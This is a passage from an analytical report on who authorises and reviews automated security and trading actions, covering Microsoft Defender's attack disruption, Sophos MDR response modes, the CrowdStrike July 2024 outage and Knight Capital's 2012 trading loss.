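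The five-level setting for device groups is misleading. Microsoft notes in its configuration guide that attack disruption can act without manual approval even at the strictest "Semi" level, where a person must approve all *remediation actions*, the steps that repair or clean up a machine. A SOC manager who chose that level would naturally think she had put the group's machines at L2. To stop automatic containment of the group, she would have to choose "No automated response", which also ends Defender's automated investigation of those machines.

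These exclusions limit which assets Defender may contain, but not how many it may contain at once. Enriquez (2026), a student at SANS, describes in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* an attack in which an intruder triggers containment so that a company's own defenses shut it down. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that when Enriquez imitated an intruder working through several accounts on a test network with 18 users, Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator, and nobody could get into the domain.

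A real company would have many more accounts, and an intruder who can already act through several of them is a serious threat even without this trick. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. Still, the test is a good reason to cap lockouts, as the invented company does at ten an hour. A cap like that would at least have slowed the damage. The test is also a good reason to exempt one well-guarded administrator account.

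Even a customer who knowingly chose attack disruption may now have a different feature. Microsoft has added user containment, the isolation of workstations and, in what it calls *predictive shielding*, restrictions at the points where it expects an attack to go next. Vendors' updates can also change a product after a customer has approved it, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024. A permission written as "attack disruption: allowed" would cover any action added later, so the row should list the individual actions, and the customer should review the decision when a new one is added.

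| Function | Who holds it for attack disruption |
|---|---|
| Enabling | Microsoft, through the default. The customer has a holder only if someone there has decided to keep the feature. |
| Parameter | Microsoft sets the confidence level and selects the action. The customer's security administrators set the exclusions. |
| Review | Microsoft's experts monitor the detectors. The customer's analysts investigate each incident and release whatever Defender contained. |

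### After the containment

Defender keeps a record of its actions that analysts can see. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a tag and a notice on the incident's page, labels on each suspended user or contained machine, and an entry in the Action center, a list of automatic and manual responses. An analyst can re-enable the user or release the machine from the Action center. The tag also appears in incident emails, but the company receives these only if someone there has subscribed.

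A record is of little use to people who don't know to look for it. CSO Online describes an incident that Enriquez witnessed in the spring of 2025. An employee typed a password into a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The detection was correct, but the organization's analysts didn't realize that their own software was responsible. They mistook the spreading restrictions for an attack and called in the security leadership. Someone who had knowingly enabled the feature would have had a reason to warn them.

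The fact that nobody reversed a decision doesn't show that it was right, either. *Level up your defense* (eyalh, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, gives an example in which 44 percent of the accounts that attack disruption had disabled were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft takes this to mean that nobody needed those accounts, and counts it as an improvement in security. That's plausible for a university with many former students' accounts. But the figure would be the same if half the owners were on leave, or if no one was reviewing the disabled accounts. A reviewer would have to contact a sample of the owners to find out which explanation is right.

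Other automation can also interfere with containment. In its configuration guide, Microsoft warns customers about scripts that regularly check that every current employee has an enabled account. Such a script could restore an attacker's access to a stolen account during the attack, because whoever wrote it was thinking about personnel records rather than containment.

A reviewer also has to account for changes in the system's behavior. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran simulated attacks against Defender on a network of eight machines. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which makes the attack software they used. On 18 May 2026 they counted 111 events in which Defender blocked an account it had contained. Two days later, with the same settings, they counted 991. Each event was a blocked attempt, not a separate lockout, and nearly all of those in the later tests involved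 a single account.

The increase doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft changed anything. Alerts from earlier tests had accumulated and raised the machines' risk scores. When the researchers cleared the alerts between runs, the starting counts fell to 2 and 71. Even with the alerts cleared, events in one run rose from 71 to 924, although the AI agent adjusting the settings had turned on no new protection. The study covers only one small network and one product, but it weakens a common argument for renewing a permission, that the last quarter went well.

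Prinos and Brush could see how often Defender blocked accounts, but not why it chose some and not others. They also had to release contained users by hand in Microsoft's web portal, because Microsoft offered no way for other software to do it. Releasing one user this way is a minor inconvenience, but releasing 200 would take many hours.

### The lockouts of April 2025

Public, dated reports in which attack disruption contained an innocent user are hard to find. Errors may be rare, or companies may prefer not to publish them. One well-documented case involves a different Microsoft feature, the part of its Entra identity service that flags accounts whose passwords may have leaked.

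On Friday, 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been storing some users' *refresh tokens*, digital passes that keep people signed in, when it should have stored only information about the tokens. It cancelled them as a precaution, but in the process accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised, and organizations found those users' accounts blocked.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how one administrator found on Saturday morning that he couldn't sign in to Teams. His logs showed that a Microsoft process had added an unfamiliar application to his organization's system at 05:00:42 UTC, and that about a minute later the application had forced him to sign in again. Microsoft's health dashboard showed no Entra problem. He suspected a false positive but reset his password anyway, which unblocked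 the account. In a statement, Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday, 20 April, a day after the events in his logs, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

Only one account was affected at his organization. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* cites an administrator with about half a dozen blocked accounts, and others who received conflicting explanations from Microsoft. Microsoft confirmed to TechRadar that it had generated the alerts inadvertently and said it had notified every affected customer. Field Effect, which sells a competing detection service, said security teams lost hours of a holiday weekend to a nonexistent attack.

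Different parties held the three functions here. One of the administrators received an error code for a *conditional access policy*, a rule about who may sign in under what conditions. Customers normally control these policies. Where one caused the block, someone at the customer may well have decided that high-risk accounts should lose access, and that decision was sensible. Microsoft's risk signal failed. The customers could reverse each lockout, but only Microsoft could find the cause and prevent a repeat.

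### Authority granted by contract

In *managed detection and response* (MDR), an outside firm watches a customer's systems around the clock and deals with attacks. The customer has to say in advance how much the firm may do alone. Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, the service description that forms part of the contract, offers these choices, which Sophos calls response modes:

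- *Authorize*. Sophos acts first and tells the customer afterwards.

- *Collaborate*. Sophos investigates, but needs written consent before it responds. It may still run some queries and collect evidence without asking.

- *Collaborate then Authorize*. This is an option within Collaborate. If Sophos has made reasonable attempts to reach all of the customer's contacts and nobody acknowledges them, it may act as though the customer had chosen Authorize.

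- *Notify Only*. Sophos investigates and advises, and the customer does the rest.

Sophos' customer guide, *MDR threat response*, describes the customer as the captain and Sophos as the co-pilot under Collaborate, and Sophos as the captain under Authorize. The guide warns against using Notify Only for any length of time.

The customer must select a mode to start the service, so someone holds the enabling function from the first day, which Defender's default does not ensure. But a customer who selects Authorize permits all the possible responses together, including isolating machines, stopping programs, deleting malicious files, disabling users and changing settings. The Security Autonomy Matrix would put these in different classes, each with its own level. Sophos may also add responses to the list at its sole discretion.

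With the customer's permission, Sophos may carry out a response by hand or through its automated systems. If a Sophos analyst disables the clerk's account, someone outside her company has approved the action, but if the software does it automatically, no one has. The same permission covers both cases, so a customer who cares about the difference would need to ask which responses run automatically.

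### Who has to answer the phone

The customer must name at least two contacts, a primary and an alternate. Each must have the authority to approve a response and enough technical and business knowledge to do so. They agree to make commercially reasonable efforts to acknowledge Sophos within 60 minutes in serious cases.

An hour is about twice CrowdStrike's average breakout time, so a contact could respond within the agreed time and still approve the isolation too late. Collaborate then Authorize is meant to solve this and is a reasonable choice, but it depends on an accurate list of contacts. If both people have left the company and nobody has updated the list, Sophos will reach no one and may act alone every time, as if the company had chosen Authorize. Under plain Collaborate, with the same outdated list, Sophos would never get consent and the attack would continue.

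Suppose the payroll clerk's employer had chosen Authorize overnight. Sophos would disable her account at 3 a.m. and, if it judged the threat contained, report this in a case update and email the contacts. Sophos gives account compromise as an example of high severity, one step below critical, and at that level it promises a phone call only if the threat continues or it needs something from the customer. The clerk would probably discover the lockout before her employer did, and too late for the bank's 6 a.m. deadline.

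The customer also accepts much of the risk. It acknowledges, in capital letters, that letting Sophos change its systems could interrupt or degrade them. If it refuses a change that Sophos requests, Sophos is not liable for damage from any new or worsened attack that follows. The service description contains no payment for a wrong isolation, so a customer seeking one would have to rely on the rest of the agreement. It does provide a credit for slow responses in the more expensive tier, so these terms give Sophos a financial incentive to act quickly but no comparable incentive to act correctly. Sophos commits to respond within an hour in 90 percent of serious cases, and a customer can claim the credit if Sophos misses that target in more than three months out of twelve. The credit is 5 percent of the previous billing cycle's fees or $5,000, whichever is less.

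Many smaller businesses buy the service through a local IT firm, or *managed service provider* (MSP). The MSP has to act as the contact, obtain the business's consent and explain the risks. The person who approves isolating a shop's server may therefore work for the MSP rather than the shop or Sophos. If the MSP explained the risks badly, the shop's owner may not know that anyone can disconnect the server.

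| Function | Who holds it under Sophos MDR |
|---|---|
| Enabling | The customer or its MSP, by selecting a response mode |
| Parameter | Sophos classifies severity and decides which responses the service supports. The customer keeps the contacts current and connects the systems on which Sophos may act. |
| Review | Sophos judges whether the activity was malicious. The customer sees the effect on its business. |

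Review is the weakest row because each firm has only part of the evidence. Sophos knows which signals led to the lockout, while the help desk knows that the clerk was travelling and that the bank didn't receive its file. Unless the help desk tells Sophos, neither firm counts an error, and nothing in the service description requires either firm to do so. Sophos logs its access and reports on its responses, but it chooses the form and frequency of those reports and treats custom reports as separate work.

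The customer can fix most of this. Once a month, someone could list every account and machine that Sophos contained, ask the affected department whether the action was right, and report any mistakes to Sophos. The same person could call the two contacts to check that they still work there.

### Whether to wait for a person

Practitioners disagree about how much containment should happen without approval, and many of those who argue for speed sell tools for it. *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries*, a white paper from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, puts the time to data theft at 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, and recommends autonomous containment. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant, told CSO Online that human response times are effectively obsolete because an attacker may already be encrypting files by the time an analyst sees the alert.

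An analyst with a short queue could make several checks and approve an action within 72 minutes, but the queue of almost two hours at the invented company is too long. The argument for speed is therefore strongest at night and in small teams, and weaker for a large SOC with people on shift.

The opposing argument is that software lacks context. Defender may have strong evidence that someone stole an account but no information that the account's owner pays 2,000 people in the morning. Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, which sells security training, told CSO Online that organizations must tune automatic isolation carefully, or attackers can use it against administrators' accounts to delay the response. But he considered the feature most important for organizations with understaffed security teams.

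Those organizations are also the least likely to have anyone who can tune it, so the right default is hard to choose. If Microsoft shipped attack disruption switched off, many small firms would never turn it on, and some would lose everything to ransomware. Microsoft's spokesperson told CSO Online that opting out materially increases risk, and recommended "targeted, intentional configuration" instead of a blanket opt-out. That is good advice for a firm with a security administrator, but it is somewhat at odds with the company's own documentation, which discourages exclusions.

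Involving a human is also not enough to provide context, because a night analyst at an outside provider may not know about the payroll deadline. Sophos' requirement that contacts have business knowledge as well as authority is therefore sensible, and a company that fills both contact positions with network engineers defeats its purpose.

Others take a position between the two camps and would let software act under prior authorization, with people reviewing the results. *Governing Autonomous Response*, from Vijilan, another security vendor, proposes a staged promotion much like the one in Zeltser's isolation row. The software begins by making recommendations, and the narrowest and most reversible actions are automated first. Vijilan writes that trust is "not granted by purchase". eSecurity Planet's *Autonomous AI Defense* complains of human oversight that borders on the bureaucratic, but would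 still keep people for high-risk decisions.

Defender's default reverses Vijilan's order, since containment is available from the start and the evidence for it comes from other customers. Microsoft can fairly reply that it can observe far more attacks in a month than one small firm will see in decades, and that a firm is exposed while it spends its first quarter only watching. Acting from the first day is reasonable for a workstation that Defender releases automatically after a time, even without local evidence, because a mistake usually does little harm. The company's own circumstances matter more for administrators' accounts and the systems that control logins, and somebody at the company should decide before Defender acts on them.

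Microsoft could leave attack disruption on and still get that decision. Its setup process could list the actions the feature may take and require an administrator to accept or change them under their own name within, say, 30 days. Sophos already requires a choice of mode before its service begins. However, a named choice would not provide staff to review the actions, and a small firm with no SOC would still need someone who could restore the clerk's account at 3 a.m.

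## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Security software vendors regularly send updates to customers' machines, and these usually take effect without the customer reviewing them. On 19 July 2024, one such update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. The figure is Microsoft's estimate, quoted in TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies.

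The failure came from a faulty update to CrowdStrike's product, Falcon. Falcon had not mistaken a harmless program for an attack or isolated anything, so a confidence threshold or a cap on lockouts would have made no difference. For customers, the update was still an automated security action, because it changed their machines without their approval.

### Sensor software and detection content

Falcon runs a program called a *sensor* on each machine it protects. CrowdStrike can update the sensor by releasing a new version of the software or by sending *detection content*, a file of patterns for the existing sensor to look for. If an engineer at CrowdStrike learns that a new attack tool opens a connection with a particular name, she can describe the connection in a pattern and send that pattern to customers' machines without changing the software.

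According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company put each new sensor version through automated and manual tests, ran it on its own machines, and released it to early adopters before everyone else. The process for detection content was much shorter. A program called the Content Validator checked each new pattern, and CrowdStrike then published it.

CrowdStrike treated detection content as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can stop the whole machine. Falcon's sensor runs partly in the kernel and reads detection content there, so a bad data file could do as much damage as bad software.

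Microsoft's certification of the sensor didn't close this gap. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of the sensor for extensive tests, but these use the content files that exist at the time, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse *named pipes*, channels through which programs on a Windows machine exchange data. Engineers fill in the template's fields to describe suspicious activity. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of fields. The file that defined the template listed 21, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

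The mismatch stayed hidden because the last field held a *wildcard*, which matches anything, in all 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases and in the four patterns it released between 5 March and 24 April. With a wildcard there, the sensor did not need the missing value.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed it because the definition file allowed for 21 fields, but that file had never matched the sensor's code. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

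CrowdStrike published the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The file could crash any Windows machine that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and downloaded it in that time. This put servers that ran around the clock at risk but spared laptops that were closed. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it but did not restart those that had crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online.

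Replacing a content file with the previous one is normally easy, so such an update would probably count as a Write in the Security Autonomy Matrix, a change that the software itself can undo. But this update crashed the machines that the software needed to run on to undo it. A company that judges updates by how easy they are to reverse should therefore consider what happens if an update breaks the means of reversing it.

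### What the vendor could have caught

CrowdStrike's analysis contains six findings, each about a missing or faulty safeguard. Almost any one of these safeguards would have prevented the outage or made it much smaller if it had been in place and working.

| Safeguard | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Counting the template's fields when building the sensor | Exposed the mismatch before version 7.11 went out |
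| Checking the length of the list before reading from it | Kept the sensor from reading past the 20th value |
| Testing every field with a specific criterion | Crashed a test machine during development |
| A validator that knew the sensor supplied 20 values | Rejected the pattern |
| Running each new pattern through the real sensor | Crashed a test machine before publication |
| Releasing content in stages | Crashed a small share of machines first, so that CrowdStrike could stop |

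All six were CrowdStrike's responsibility. A customer had no access to the definition file and no opportunity to test the pattern before it arrived.

CrowdStrike says in its preliminary review that it based the release of the July patterns on the March test, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier patterns. That success was weak evidence because none of the earlier patterns had used the field that caused the crash. An agent's clean record of isolations is similarly weak evidence if an analyst was rejecting its bad proposals. The review does not name the person or role that decided the evidence was good enough.

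### A setting that covered only half the updates

Falcon's customers could be cautious about new sensor versions. CrowdStrike's Sensor Update Policies let them choose, for each part of their fleet, whether to install the latest version or either of the two before it.

These policies governed sensor versions and did not hold back detection content. CrowdStrike does not say this directly, but it writes that customers have "complete control over the deployment of the sensor" and lists "greater control" over content among its planned improvements. "Greater" could mean that customers already had some control over content, but the review describes none.

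The policies could have helped only by accident. Machines running a version older than 7.11 were safe because they did not have the faulty template. But if CrowdStrike had released just two newer versions by July, a customer on the most cautious setting would have been running 7.11 and would have been exposed.

A careful customer could easily misunderstand this. Suppose the invented company's SOC manager keeps the payroll server two versions behind. Falcon's console shows the older version number, so she concludes that nothing new reaches the server until other customers have tried it. Her decision is sensible, but it applies to only one of the two kinds of update, and the server still receives new patterns at the same time as everyone else's machines. A SOC manager who picks the strictest approval level in Microsoft Defender can make a similar mistake, since automatic containment continues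 regardless.

Customers could also choose whether Falcon would only observe an activity that matched a pattern, raise an alert or block it, and this setting could have added to her confidence. A machine set only to observe would presumably have crashed too, because the fault occurred while Falcon was comparing activity with the patterns, before there was a match to act on.

| Function | New sensor versions | Detection content in July 2024 |
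|---|---|---|
| Enabling | The customer, by installing Falcon and choosing which versions to accept | The customer accepted content as part of the product; CrowdStrike decided to publish each file |
| Parameter | The customer chose how many versions to stay behind | CrowdStrike decided when each file went out and to how many machines |
| Review | CrowdStrike and its early adopters, before general release | CrowdStrike, after the file had reached customers |

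The customer's part in the right-hand column is small. Someone at the customer had bought Falcon and could have removed it, which is a kind of enabling decision. But that person could not allow the software and refuse immediate updates to its content. Only someone at CrowdStrike held the parameter function.

### Accountable without a usable control

Suppose the invented company had kept a complete authorization table that named the SOC manager as accountable for Falcon's updates. At 04:09 UTC, she would have had no setting she could change to stop the update. She could have removed Falcon or disconnected the machines beforehand, but on an ordinary day either step would have cost the company more than the update was likely to. The company would have known whom to question about the update, but naming her would not have prevented any crashes.

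A named person would still have been useful before and after the outage. Before buying Falcon, she could have asked CrowdStrike to list every kind of change it could make to the company's machines and the setting that controlled each one. If CrowdStrike said that no setting controlled detection content, she could have recorded that in the table, along with the remaining risk of losing every Windows machine at once. The head of security could then have decided whether to accept that risk or protect the backup servers with a different vendor's product. A second product costs money and needs staff who understand it, so he might reasonably have decided against it.

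She could also have prepared for recovery, which matters whatever causes the crash. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines canceled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, while United Airlines canceled about 1,500. The same faulty file hit both airlines, so some of the difference probably came from their own systems and responses. Delta's share of the blame is disputed. According to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft both claim that Delta turned down their offers of help.

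Customers could have done far more to protect themselves if they had been able to delay content updates. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so a two-hour delay would have kept it off their machines. A SOC manager could have set that delay months earlier, with no need to act during the incident.

### Staged release and the customer's new choice

CrowdStrike added the missing length check on 25 July 2024, and two days later it added a count of the fields to its build tools. It also now releases new detection patterns first to a small group of machines, known as a *canary* group, and then to successively larger groups called *rings*. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on crashes, false positives and performance before it widens or reverses the release.

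If the first ring had contained one in every hundred of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the July file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. That would still have been a serious failure for the customers in the first ring. Limiting the damage this way also depends on the problem showing up quickly, as it did here. The four earlier patterns would have passed through every ring without incident even though the fault was in the sensor, so staged release cannot replace the other five safeguards.

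Customers can now choose where and when to install content updates, and can subscribe to notes describing them. This gives them a parameter function, which someone has to hold. At the invented company, the SOC manager might send new content to 100 office laptops immediately, to the other workstations after two hours and to the payroll server after four. If the laptops crashed overnight, the delay would protect the other machines only if CrowdStrike withdrew the file in time or someone at the company was awake to stop the rollout. The manager would need to set up an alert to the analyst on duty for when several laptops drop off the network together.

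The remaining technical risk comes from how much security software runs in the kernel. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as new versions of Windows allow it, but that Windows still needs significant work before a robust security product could run without a kernel driver.

Other vendors' configuration files can cause similar failures. Computer Weekly describes a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic. A seemingly minor change made a file used by its bot management system grow larger than expected, and the file then spread across Cloudflare's network and caused crashes. Whether a change is to software or configuration does not determine how much damage it can do, so the distinction is a poor reason to review configuration changes less closely.

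### The cost of waiting

The argument against delay is that detection content exists to catch new attacks. In its executive summary of the review, CrowdStrike (2024) says regular updates let security products adapt quickly to emerging threats. CrowdStrike has an interest in defending the practice, but the point is sound. If criminals start using a new technique at noon and a pattern for it is ready at one, a customer who waits until five has four more hours in which Falcon may miss it, which is more than enough time for attackers who can move from one machine to another in half an hour.

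The delay does less harm than this suggests. Falcon's machine-learning models are separate from detection content, so they keep working while new patterns are delayed, as do the patterns already installed. Updates also differ in urgency. The July file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and waiting an hour for that data is easier to accept than going an hour without protection from an attack in progress.

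Staged release answers much of the objection because it takes hours at most to catch a crash, whereas customers who stay two sensor versions behind may wait far longer for new software. The first ring of machines gets the new patterns immediately, and the rest get them once those machines have run without crashing. CrowdStrike could move through the rings faster for an urgent threat if it accepted a higher risk of a bad update.

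It does not answer the objection completely. Customers in the last ring stay exposed to new threats the longest, and those in the first risk a crash on everyone's behalf. If every customer chose to wait two hours, no customer's machines would reveal a fault during the wait, and a faulty update would then crash them all at once. CrowdStrike can avoid this by testing on its own machines and recruiting volunteers, as it already did for sensor versions. A company can help by putting some of its less important machines in an early ring, where they also get new detections sooner.

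The right delay therefore depends on how each machine is used, which only someone at the customer knows. A laptop whose user opens email attachments all day should probably get new content early, because it is more likely to encounter a new attack and its loss would inconvenience one person. A server that runs flight schedules could reasonably wait a few hours.

### Delta and the courts

Delta says the outage cost it more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024 on claims including breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta in turn. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's case and let the rest continue. In its quarterly report of June 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence. No court has yet decided who was responsible for Delta's losses.

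The trespass claim bears on the enabling function. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, CrowdStrike maintains that its subscription agreement authorized it to access and update Delta's systems. Delta argues that this access was unauthorized and alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny. The judge found the allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed, which means only that Delta may try to prove them. If CrowdStrike wins on this point, a general contract clause may be enough to permit a kind of change the customer has never considered separately. If Delta wins, vendors will have good reason to ask for more specific permission.

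News outlets disagreed about which side the ruling favored. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* described a heavy defeat for Delta. The difference comes largely from the *economic loss rule*, which bars a plaintiff from using claims such as negligence to recover losses that a contract already covers. Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against applying the rule, noting that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid it.

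Delta's 2022 contract with CrowdStrike limits liability and excludes indirect damages. CrowdStrike told FOX 5 Atlanta it was confident that any remaining claims would be capped in the single-digit millions of dollars or fail (*Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*). Even $9 million would be less than 2 percent of what Delta says it lost. Delta could therefore prove that CrowdStrike was responsible and still bear nearly all of the cost, unless it also proves something, such as gross negligence, that exempts its claims from the cap.

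The other cases have settled even less about fault. A federal court in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons. Curley (2026), in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, reports that a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to take the case in September. The same Texas court dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026, partly because they had shown no plausible motive for fraud. The court said that mismanagement alone would not support their claim.

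In June 2026 the US Transportation Department also closed its investigation of Delta, after finding that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage. The investigation covered Delta's treatment of customers, not who caused the computer crash.

The outage still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million in expenses up to April 2026, after expected insurance payments, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its annual report and the later quarterly report combined. That is less than half of what Delta alone says it lost. The total includes legal and professional fees but excludes the packages that CrowdStrike offered customers to keep their business.

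## Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

CrowdStrike's review of its outage does not name anyone who decided the July file was safe to publish. European brokerages have to record who made and who approved each significant change to their trading software.

Brokerages are a useful comparison for security teams because most no longer approve individual actions. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, too many for anyone to check each one. Regulators instead expect firms to have identifiable people who answer for the program. One of these rules was already in force when Knight Capital, an American firm, lost a very large sum because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier.

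### An old feature that could still run

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

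The fault was in Knight's *router*, the program that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges. A router often has to split an order. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the first exchange has only 300 for sale, the router buys those and looks elsewhere for the other 700. It also has to count the shares it has bought so that it stops at 1,000.

An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, once had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept buying or selling after an order was complete, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

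In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new program for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the *flag* (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code over several days from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check. The flag would now start the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

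Knight had installed the code in stages, a precaution much like the one CrowdStrike adopted in 2024. This didn't help, presumably because the New York program only began on 1 August and no orders carried the flag before then.

### Forty-five minutes

The first signs of trouble were 97 automated emails that one of Knight's systems sent to a group of staff, starting at about 8:01 a.m. The emails cited the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who skimmed one might also have thought it simply confirmed that an obsolete feature was off. But a person whose job was to read them would have had almost an hour and a half before the market opened to ask why Power Peg was causing errors.

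After the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information and kept trading. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

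As soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions eventually came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. The rollback was a mistake because it restored the old code without removing the flag from the orders, although undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most outages. The rollback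 path that Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix requires should therefore describe the state the system will return to, and somebody should test it.

At each step, at least one of the three functions had no effective holder:

| When | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight retired Power Peg but left it able to run | Enabling: nobody withdrew the permission in the software |
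| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | Parameter: nobody made sure that Power Peg still had a limit |
| From 27 July 2012 | One server kept the old code | Enabling: nobody confirmed that all eight servers ran what the firm had approved |
| 8:01 a.m., 1 August | The emails began | Review: nobody had the job of reading them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The position passed $2 million | Parameter: someone had chosen a limit, but no software enforced it |
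| The next 45 minutes | Staff searched for the fault in a live system | Enabling: nobody had instructions on when to disconnect the router |

Retired code is an orphaned action that is especially hard to spot. When a role-holder leaves, anyone who looks for the permission can still find it, but people at Knight believed they had ended Power Peg's permission in 2003. An authorization table with expiry dates would not have helped, because a careful manager would have closed Power Peg's row that year and had no reason to look at it again. For the next nine years, the table would have listed the permission as closed while the code could still run.

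The same thing could easily happen in a SOC. Suppose the invented company has a playbook that disables the account of anyone whose ticket is labeled "urgent". The SOC stops using it but leaves it installed, and two years later the help desk starts using "urgent" for broken laptops. The playbook then disables the account of every employee who reports a broken laptop. To prevent this, the company would have to delete a playbook when it closes the row, or at least revoke the login that the playbook uses.

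### A year of reviews

The SEC's main rule on automated trading, Rule 15c3-5 or the *Market Access Rule*, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Knight had to start complying in July 2011, so it had a year to review its controls before they failed, and it did carry out reviews.

Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it never found out that a control was missing. Its written description of the controls left out whole trading groups, and later reviewers spent much of their time correcting the document before they could evaluate anything. Employees disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to judge the controls or just to confirm that they existed.

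In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market reopened. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster checklist. These were good repairs to that system, but Knight should also have considered whether its other systems could send orders by mistake, as one of them did ten months later.

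In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires, supported by certificates from eight senior employees. The SEC found his certificate defective because he had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. He had not noticed the drafting error. Correct wording would have made no difference on 1 August, because the certificates depended on the quality of the reviews behind them, and he and the eight employees sincerely believed that the controls were adequate.

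The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost. Courthouse News described the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. The order was against the firm alone and does not identify who decided to leave Power Peg on the servers. It also required an outside consultant to review Knight's controls and certify that they were reasonably designed. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's written approval, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years afterward. That is a much stricter standard of independence than the optional outside review in Zeltser's matrix.

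### What the United States requires

The Market Access Rule mainly requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicate. With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", as the SEC explains in its staff guidance. CrowdStrike customers had no comparable controls for detection content in July 2024.

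The broker must also review its controls at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply and that the review took place, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC's notice adopting the rule. No one has to approve a particular trading program by name, so the rule is weak on the enabling function. Complying isn't especially expensive, at roughly $92,000 a year per broker for staff time and equipment, based on SEC estimates for about 500 brokers reported in PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*.

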